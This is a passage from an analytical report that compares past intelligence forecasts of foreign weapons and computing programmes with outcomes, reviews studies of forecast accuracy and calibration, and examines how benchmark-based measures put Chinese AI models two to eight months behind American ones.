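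Wolcott (1993), in *Soviet Advanced Technology*, later studied the fastest Soviet machines with the help of engineers who had built them. The most advanced took more than ten years to develop and were unreliable. The El'brus-2, which the CIA had picked as the likely first Soviet supercomputer, entered volume production only in the second half of the 1980s. The first American supercomputer went to a customer in 1976, so a lag of at least nine years was about right. Two faster Soviet machines were still prototypes in 1992, and Wolcott doubted they would ever enter series production.

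Wolcott also confirms much of the CIA's explanation. In 1985 its analysts blamed rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that discouraged quality, and managers who gained nothing by taking risks. Wolcott describes factories that resisted new products because retooling would make them miss their targets, and designers who depended on a single supplier for a critical part. It is sometimes correct to discount a country's capabilities, and in this case the analysts could explain why.

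The CIA's forecasts were less accurate on breakthroughs. The agency gave the Soviets about an even chance of a major advance in fields such as optical computing, which might have made up for some of their weaknesses, but no such advance came. Soviet output of fast computers collapsed after 1990, but the economy and the state were collapsing too, so the final widening of the gap is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. Wolcott covers only high-performance machines, so there is no comparable check on the estimates for memory chips and microprocessors.

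The CIA succeeded partly because its task was easier. Its analysts could read Soviet catalogues, look at machines at trade fairs and, in at least one case, have an American company examine a chip. They were mostly describing the present and looking two or three years ahead. The analysts who forecast the Soviet bomb had none of these advantages.

The discount didn't apply to every Soviet technology, either. A 1988 Pentagon study, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, found that the United States had a sizable advantage in data processing and microelectronics but that the Soviets matched or led the West in tanks and artillery. An analyst who applied the computer lag to tanks would have been wrong by a decade. Applying the Soviet computer lag to Chinese AI would be just as risky, since Chinese AI companies compete with each other, publish their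 methods and don't work to production quotas.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American analysts knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon and was buying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. They missed Iraq's larger effort to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends the paths of uranium ions and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb but largely abandoned it after World War II because gas diffusion was cheaper.

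Cost comparisons left out an advantage that the old method had for Iraq, whose engineers could make much of the equipment at home, without the specialised imports that foreign governments were watching. International inspectors uncovered the programme in the summer of 1991, after a defector had described it, and photographed trucks carrying away the huge magnets. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that the target list at the start of the air war contained only two nuclear sites, while inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

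The analysts underestimated Iraq through mirror imaging, because they assumed that it would take the route a rich country would choose at the time. The CIA didn't recognise Iraq's electromagnetic plants, although it had considered that method before. In 1965 it had supposed that China was using an electromagnetic plant, which no one could find, for the final stage of enriching its uranium.

In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had tried in 1990 and 1991 to make a bomb from the fuel of its research reactors, and that it had put biological agents into weapons. Analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq hid things well, that its denials were worthless and that finding nothing proved little. When the inspectors left in December 1998, the analysts lost their best source of evidence.

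In October 2002, most American agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade, and by 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own bomb material. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. Energy Department experts doubted the main evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes, because they thought the tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

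The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the errors found in 1991 had left analysts determined not to repeat them. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence (2004) likewise found that overreaction to past mistakes had influenced the assessments. This reaction shifted the burden of proof. Before 1991, analysts left a programme out of their estimates if they had seen no evidence of it. By 2002, they could suppose that Iraq had concealed one, so the absence of evidence no longer lowered the estimate.

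The earlier mistake was only one cause. American and British analysts also relied on bad sources, including an Iraqi defector who made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Saddam himself wanted his neighbours to be unsure what weapons he had. But the memory of 1991 explains why analysts without good information all overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes.

The error in the forecast of a bomb between 2007 and 2009 can't be given in years, because the bomb never came. The forecast is an overestimate of unlimited size. Counting only weapons that eventually appeared would exclude it and make analysts seem to underestimate more often than they do.

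### Japan's Fifth Generation

In April 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. The machines were to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and eventually to understand speech and translate between languages. Researchers had presented the plan at an open conference in Tokyo the year before.

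The best-known American account of Japan's plan was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They warned that Japan could take the lead in the next era of computing, and with it much of the United States' economic power, and they called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum worked on the kind of knowledge-based programs the Japanese had chosen, so he was well placed to judge the plan but also stood to gain if Washington took it seriously. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the book in the *New York Review of Books* the same year.

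The Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, and Britain set up the Alvey programme, both partly in response to the warning about Japanese computing.

By 1992 the project had spent roughly $400 million. It had built experimental machines with hundreds of processors, written an operating system and programming languages for them, and trained a generation of researchers. The parallel hardware came closest to the plan, but the project did not achieve fluent speech or translation. Ordinary computers had also improved so fast that few companies wanted special machines for logic. Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that June that the project had failed to meet many of its goals and that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone.

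Able people treated the Fifth Generation project's list of aims as a forecast because Japan had recently earned some credibility. Its companies had taken much of the world market for the newest memory chips after an earlier project that the same ministry had organised. But memory chips were a known product, which the Japanese had to make better and more cheaply, while the Fifth Generation project was supposed to invent something new by a method that nobody had shown to work. Observers assumed that Japan would do original research as fast as it had caught up. They used no American timeline, and they overestimated Japan because of its national record, whereas the CIA had underestimated the Soviet Union's progress towards a bomb because of its view of the country.

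### Plans, missing evidence and the last mistake

Stated plans pushed estimates up. Wohlstetter notes that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried hard to convince the world that he had a large ICBM programme, and Japan's ministry had good reason to describe its project in grand terms. Plans distorted estimates less when analysts could compare them with products. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* says that the Soviets meant to equal the West's technical, economic and military strength by 2000, but that they had a lot of ground to make up.

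Poor observation made forecasting errors larger but did not determine whether the forecasts were too high or too low. When they could see too little, analysts overestimated the Soviet missile program in 1957, underestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 1990 and overestimated them in 2002. Errors also occurred when observation was good. Satellites gave an almost perfect count of the missiles the Soviets were building in the 1960s, but the five-year forecasts were still far too low. Observers also misjudged Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, although it hid almost nothing.

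When evidence was thin, analysts often leaned away from their last mistake. If they always did, their errors would alternate and roughly cancel over a long enough period, leaving no steady bias but making each new estimate worse than it had to be. The swings were slow, though, so the bias someone finds depends on the years they check. The low missile forecasts lasted for most of a decade, and the suspicion that Iraq was hiding a weapons programme lasted for 12 years. Wohlstetter checked only the forecasts of the 1960s and found underestimates almost everywhere, but the forecasts of 1957 to 1961 hugely overestimated the same weapon.

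## What studies that score many intelligence estimates have found

Wohlstetter's result depended heavily on which years he counted. The problem is worse for anyone who learns about intelligence from famous cases, because governments and newspapers choose those cases and mostly choose failures. For example, American agencies wrote a post-mortem in 1961 on their slowness to notice Israel's nuclear programme and another after India's nuclear test of 1974. If agencies got 190 of 200 estimates right, and inquiries examined all ten failures but only two of the successes, someone who read the inquiries would find errors in ten of 12 cases, although the true error rate was 5%.

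Famous cases probably also include a disproportionate number of underestimates, because these end in a test or a launch that everyone notices. Few people notice an overestimate unless a government has acted on it, as in Iraq.

Scoring many estimates by one rule avoids both distortions, but a warning can still look like a false alarm if it leads other governments to stop a weapons programme before the weapon appears.

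### Four counts of nuclear estimates

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass spent several years in archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. For example, the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that West German intelligence still had no proof in 1985 that Israel had nuclear weapons. Bollfrass also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

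His ratio is the strongest statistical support for the idea that analysts habitually underestimate foreign programmes, but it may be based on few American errors. If 92% of estimates are right, 100 estimates contain eight errors, of which about seven would be underestimates and one an overestimate. Reclassifying two of the underestimates as overestimates would change the ratio from seven to one to five to three. The German services may also have made many of the errors. If each of the four services had supplied the same number of estimates, the two German ones would account for at least five-sixths of the errors. The article gives neither the number of estimates nor the rule for calling one correct, so it is hard to say how reliable the ratio is.

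Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) describes its method more openly but covers a narrower subject, how well American analysts judged whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. Miller used National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966, which give the agreed view of all the American intelligence agencies. He excluded 54 assessments that were too vague to test because they used words such as "could" or "might", which left 199 (*Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*). He counted an assessment as correct if it put the odds of an event above 50% and the event happened in the stated period, or if it put the odds below 50% and the event didn't happen.

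Close to 80% were correct. The share rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960 and stayed above 80% in 1961 and 1963. Miller's percentages also make it possible to work out how many errors went each way:

| Period | Wrong when analysts said a country would seek weapons | Wrong when they said it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 32 | 4 of 11 |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 51 | 13 of 105 |

In the late 1950s the analysts raised more than four false alarms for every programme they missed. In the 1960s they missed 13 programmes and raised 8 false alarms, a difference that could easily be chance. The statements they made with certainty also became more reliable. Six of 14 were true in 1957 and 1958, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

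Miller thinks the analysts learnt from their early failures. He doubts that the new Corona spy satellites explain the improvement, because the estimates had improved for the European allies and Japan, while the satellites mostly photographed other countries. The improvement also remains when he uses another scholar's list of which countries really wanted the bomb, with the share of correct assessments falling only to 75%.

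Hostility toward a rival can't explain most of the early false alarms. The countries that analysts wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s included Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. In Miller's regressions, analysts were about 25 percentage points less likely to miss a programme in an adversary than in other countries. This is some evidence against complacency about rivals, but part of the difference is automatic because the countries he counts as adversaries include the Warsaw Pact countries, which had no weapons programmes to miss.

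Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount took a much less favourable view of American intelligence in *Misestimation* (2014), which catalogues errors in both directions. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined 16 of the 25 states that had supposedly tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade*, an article on Montgomery's research, counts nine overestimates among the 16 countries, which ran from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Analysts therefore underestimated or correctly judged the other seven, a smaller gap than "much more often" suggests.

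Jonas Schneider likewise argues in a 2020 chapter that American agencies overpredicted the spread of nuclear weapons. He blames their focus on which countries could build a bomb. Many more countries could build one than ever wanted to, so counting the capable ones overstates the number of future nuclear powers. Schneider also argues that the forecasts helped prompt American policies against proliferation. If so, some forecasts may have looked wrong partly because governments acted on them.

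### Who will try, and how fast they will get there

Much of this conflict disappears if we separate whether a country will try to build a bomb from how fast it will progress if it does. Suppose that 12 countries could build a bomb and analysts predict that six of them will do so within ten years. Only two of the six do, and both test a bomb a year earlier than the analysts expected. Someone counting countries would find four overestimates, while someone comparing dates would find two underestimates, because the other four countries have no test date to compare. Schneider and Bollfrass could therefore both be right about the same analysts.

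In Miller's study, a good score on intention is little evidence that analysts got the dates right. The estimates looked ten years ahead by default, so an assessment that a country would seek weapons within that period counts as correct whether the country starts the next month or nine years later. The analysts could have had a perfect score and what this report calls a signed error of many years.

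Miller marks 13 of the 15 American assessments of Chinese intentions as correct, but over the same period the analysts misjudged the timing of China's weapon-grade uranium by about five years.

Bollfrass examined American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021). He included only full analyses that government bodies had prepared for senior decision-makers, which excludes most routine reporting. The analysts usually described a country's existing facilities accurately. Their predictions were less accurate, mainly because they didn't know what the country's leaders intended.

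British intelligence estimated in 1965 that India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, and American intelligence estimated in 1966 that it could do so within a year. Indian scientists formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in May 1974, so both estimates probably overstated India's technical pace. The test came as a surprise because analysts misjudged India's intentions. They assumed that India would honour its promises about the peaceful use of foreign equipment, but it used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

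After India's 1974 nuclear test, analysts made the opposite mistake and overestimated its intention to build weapons. In an October 1974 estimate, American analysts judged that India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons and might already have started. India didn't decide to build an arsenal until 1989. Bollfrass thinks analysts were partly compensating for having missed the test, much as they later did with Iraq.

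Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, in May 1974. The forecast was correct as written, but ministers who relied on it would not have felt well informed when the test took place.

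Studies disagree about countries that did try to build nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Mount find mostly overestimates, while Bollfrass finds mostly underestimates. Montgomery lists North Korea among the overestimates, and Bollfrass lists it among the underestimates. Montgomery doubted the American warnings of the early 2000s about a secret North Korean uranium enrichment plant, and in 2010 he still thought them dubious. That November, North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The plant doesn't prove that the programme was as advanced in 2002 as American officials had claimed, but it makes their warnings much more credible than they seemed a few months earlier. Someone who scores an estimate of a secret programme before its progress is revealed is likely to count it as an overestimate, as American analysts did with the DF-2 missile.

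The two counts also treat failure differently. Montgomery and Mount give each country one verdict, and their list includes programmes that never produced a bomb, such as Libya's and Iraq's. Any forecast that such a programme would succeed is an overestimate. Bollfrass counts estimates, so a country that agencies assessed many times has more influence on his result. Forecasters may well overrate programmes that fail and underrate those that succeed, because they can't tell in advance which is which and predict something in between. A list of successful programmes would then show a bias toward underestimation even if the forecasts were right on average.

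That matters for China, which has already built competitive AI models. Someone who looks back at China's successes will tend to find forecasts that were too low, and should check whether the same forecasters also expected successes that didn't happen.

Bollfrass and Montgomery also give different reasons to expect errors. Montgomery thinks existing policy distorts the estimates, and notes that warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened. Bollfrass, in his later article, finds that clear overestimates were a minority and that analysts were more likely to make them when they expected an arms race. The evidence for that link is modest, because it held to some extent for India but not for Argentina. If the link holds more generally, talk of an AI race between the United States and China would push estimates of Chinese AI up.

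Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse on large and complex programmes and those that relied heavily on imports. Both descriptions fit Chinese AI. This is a reason to expect larger errors, though they could be in either direction.

### How sure forecasters are, and how sure they should be

The nuclear studies mostly assess whether a forecast was right. Testing whether forecasters claim too much certainty requires many forecasts with stated probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

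Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had privately attached probabilities to their forecasts, but the finished reports left these out. From 3,881 judgements, Mandel and Barnes kept the unconditional predictions that had a probability and an outcome clear enough to score. A few further exclusions left 1,514. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of a shared sample of 50 forecasts.

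In 94% of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a high probability happened more often than they forecast, and events they gave a low probability happened less often.

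Mandel and Barnes then tested whether they could correct this caution afterwards. If *f* is the analyst's probability, the corrected probability is

*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

where *a* controls how far the correction pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. The best value for these analysts was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into one of about 92%. The correction reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so a new set of forecasts would probably benefit less. They also warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

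The Canadian analysts also did well on the forecasts that experts had marked as harder, so the result doesn't depend only on easy predictions. One easy forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to choose to start a war in the next six months, and most six-month periods pass without one. Mandel and Barnes had excluded vague forecasts, but when they put these back in as 50% guesses, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In a second study, of 2,013 forecasts that used words rather than numbers, Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy and too little confidence.

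Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found the opposite problem. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners, nearly all of them students at four military colleges. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the 63,130 judgements were about present facts, and the rest were about the future.

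When the officials said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

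Friedman and the Canadian researchers measured different things. Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly and alone, often on matters outside their own work. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, chose which forecasts to make, and had to defend them to a manager. *Too soon to tell* (2019) suggests that having to answer for a forecast may also explain why analysts were most cautious about the important ones. Official estimates of foreign AI are more like the Canadian reports, while a minister's remark or a comment in an interview is more like Friedman's survey. It would be a mistake to apply Friedman's figure of 58% to a reviewed intelligence estimate, or to assume that an official speaking off the cuff is as reliable as the Canadian analysts.

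Overconfidence can lead to overestimates or underestimates. A forecaster can be too sure that China will reach a given level of AI by 2028, or too sure that it won't. But Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he put to them. He wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each version to half of the respondents. For one question, half estimated the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across the questions they added up to 110%.

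This can mislead anyone who collects forecasts about foreign AI. If half of a group judges the chance that China will match a certain American model by 2028 and the other half judges the chance that it won't, both halves may answer 55% on average. The group would then seem to give China a 55% or 45% chance, depending on the wording. A ten-point lean in a set of forecasts could therefore come from the wording of the questions rather than from any view about China.

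### What training and structured methods achieve

Friedman gave a random part of his sample a text to read before the survey, and they spent two minutes on it on average. They read that earlier participants had been much too confident and that almost everyone would have scored better with more cautious answers, and they saw a chart of the results. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read the text, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

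So brief training helps only modestly, and even the group that had read the text did worse than someone who always says 50%. Each person took the survey once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. More caution would also have hurt the Canadian analysts, who were already too cautious. Friedman cites other experiments in which longer training helped, including one that used six instructional videos for intelligence analysts and one that used a one-hour course for volunteer forecasters.

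Intelligence agencies also teach analysts fixed procedures for reasoning, known as structured analytic techniques. In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down the beliefs on which a judgement depends and ask what would follow if each were false. This seems well suited to national discounts. The CIA's analysts in 1947 would have had to write down an assumption that nobody had questioned, that their figures for Soviet uranium ore were roughly right. But analysts can write down a false assumption and still keep it if they all believe it, and researchers seem to have run few experiments on whether the method makes forecasts more accurate.

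Researchers have done more work on *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list all the plausible explanations in a table, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop them from collecting support for the answer they already favour.

The results are disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith's experiment, published in 2019, found no significant reduction. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learnt the method with others from the same intake who hadn't. The trained group was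 better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. Simple arithmetic helped far more, cutting the average error by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

These experiments used short, artificial problems, and a method might help more in work that takes months. *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), by Welton Chang and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that most techniques correct for one known bias but give the analyst no way to know when to stop correcting. An analyst who has learnt to distrust every national discount may begin to reject justified ones, such as the discount for Soviet computers, and so overestimate capabilities instead of underestimating them.

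### The American timeline as a cause of error

None of these researchers measured whether forecasts went wrong because analysts had started from a Western timeline. Doing so would require recording, for each estimate, whether the analysts had counted forward from an American programme, from which milestone and at what pace, and then comparing the errors with those in estimates made some other way. Miller's assessments of intention have no reference interval. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts about politics, and Friedman's officials mostly judged present facts. Montgomery and Mount grouped the causes of errors under policy, culture, organisations and institutions, but a borrowed timeline could have caused an error in any of these groups. Bollfrass comes closest when he suggests that American analysts explained other countries' nuclear choices by security rivalry because their own country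 had one with the Soviet Union, but this is mirror imaging about motives rather than speed.

According to the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery*, a profile that summarises his research, every other country that developed nuclear weapons took longer than the Manhattan Project did. An analyst who applied the American timeline to any of their whole nuclear programmes would have predicted too early a date. It was therefore correct to allow each country some extra time, even if the Soviet Union needed almost none between its first reactor and its first bomb.

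The wartime Manhattan Project set a timeline that was unusually hard to match, but the United States took its time developing a hydrogen bomb, and China easily beat that pace. American AI companies are spending heavily and competing hard with each other, which is more like the Manhattan Project than the slow start of the American hydrogen bomb program. This alone suggests that forecasts for other countries based on the American AI timeline would be too early, unless copying saves the followers more time than haste saved the leaders.

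## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and how that is measured

To score a forecast about Chinese AI, analysts have to infer from test scores when a Chinese model reached the predicted level. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, was about two months behind the best American models on some tests and about eight months behind on others. The same forecast could therefore be too late by one measure and too early by the other.

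### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses *item response theory*, a method for scoring exams. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the index gives each benchmark a difficulty, the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, how sharply scores rise with ability. It then estimates each model's ability as the value that best fits the model's scores on all the benchmarks it took.

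This puts two models on one scale even if they took different tests, which is useful because tests go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because recent models all score near the top of an old test and old models fail almost everything on a new one.

To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model at that time and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The average lag over all days from 2023 to the end of 2025 is seven months.

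Under this rule, the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. It peaked at 14 months, twice the average, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. These peaks matter to forecasters because people usually ask when China will match a particular American model, and the peaks measure how long that takes.

The same thing happened with GPT-5. In a later table from Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came within a point of GPT-5's score of 150 on 31 March 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April with 151.6. China matched GPT-5 about eight months after its release in August 2025. But the daily rule gives a lag of five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out, because no American model had beaten 151.6 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Both figures are correct, but adding the five-month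 lag to an American model's release date will probably give too early a date for when China will match that model.

Small changes in the scores can also move the lag by months. In the table behind the seven-month average, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 is 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, a lag of seven and a half months. In the later table, DeepSeek-V3.2, released that same day, is 0.8 points below o3 and just under one point below xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. Under the one-point rule it counts as equal to both, so the lag is measured from GPT-5's release in August and falls to less than four months. Epoch AI's estimates of the same models' ability had changed by less than two points between the tables.

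### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In its 2025 tests, DeepSeek's earlier models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American models. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used a simpler item response model than Epoch AI's, with no separate slopes. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

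probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success, the probability of solving the task divided by the probability of failing, are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, which gives the weights below.

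| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
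| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The two held-out benchmarks are PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 questions private, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

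CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12, times as high. If GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving a task (odds of 4 to 1), DeepSeek V4 Pro has a chance of roughly 24%.

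Converted to odds, the average scores differ that much only on OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 solved every problem and so has infinite odds. That doesn't contradict the statistical model. Suppose two AI models solve nearly all of the easy half of a test, but the better one solves 50% of the hard half and the weaker one 7%. The better one has 12 times the odds on each hard task, but the averages are about 75% and 53%, a difference of less than three times in odds.

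CAISI estimated the lag by fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. The American line is about eight months ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro also performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. A later table from Epoch AI shows that Chinese models took the same time to reach GPT-5's level, which is a useful check because Epoch AI didn't use CAISI's weights.

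### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own technical report shows V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented its scores, since CAISI repeated its GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result.

The disagreement comes from three benchmarks: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On these, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17. On the other six, it trails GPT-5.5 by at most seven points and beats Opus 4.6 on four. DeepSeek left the first three out of its report, while CAISI's rule gives them half the total weight.

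Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly are held-out, so contamination may have inflated its scores on public tests. A company can also train its models heavily on the kinds of question in public tests without the models ever seeing the answers. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones, and thinks such training may be the reason. But CAISI drew the third test, a set of hacking challenges, from an existing platform and doesn't list it as held-out. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have done badly there because it is weak at hacking, which wouldn't mean that its other scores are inflated.

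CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, but giving hacking as much weight as all of mathematics was a matter of judgement. It estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the benchmark. The mathematics tests were too easy to distinguish the models well, since the American models scored at least 92% on each of them. Harder tests might have shown a wider gap in mathematics, which The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* calls the one area where DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches the top American models.

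Eight months is the better estimate of the gap in general ability, because a general measure should include tasks that the developer didn't choose. A company that only wants a model for the kinds of tasks in DeepSeek's report could reasonably use the two-month figure.

### Why points and months can move apart

Stanford HAI put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, two months before CAISI reported eight months. These figures can both be right. A lag in months depends on how quickly the leader's score was rising:

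lag ≈ score gap / monthly rise in the leader's score

A three-point gap in test scores means a lag of one month if the leader gains three points a month, and six months if it gains half a point a month. Scores usually rise slowly near a test's maximum, so a small gap there can mean a long lag.

If American progress speeds up, Chinese models can also fall further behind in test scores while staying eight months behind in time. On CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Had it risen half as fast, the same eight-month lag would have meant a gap of 230 points, or three and a half times the odds instead of 12 times.

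Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models don't seem to fit the formula in which the lag equals the score gap divided by the frontier's rate of progress. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight index points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gap would mean a lag of a little over six months, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months.

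Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every score. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up. When it instead requires the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. The 5% rule counts uncertain cases as catching up, so poorer data can make the lag look shorter.

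### Other estimates

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The same month, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which was out by June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber ability.

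A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about security threats, compared Chinese and American models in 2025.

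| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
| Recorded Future | Chinese and American models, 2025 | 3 to 6 |
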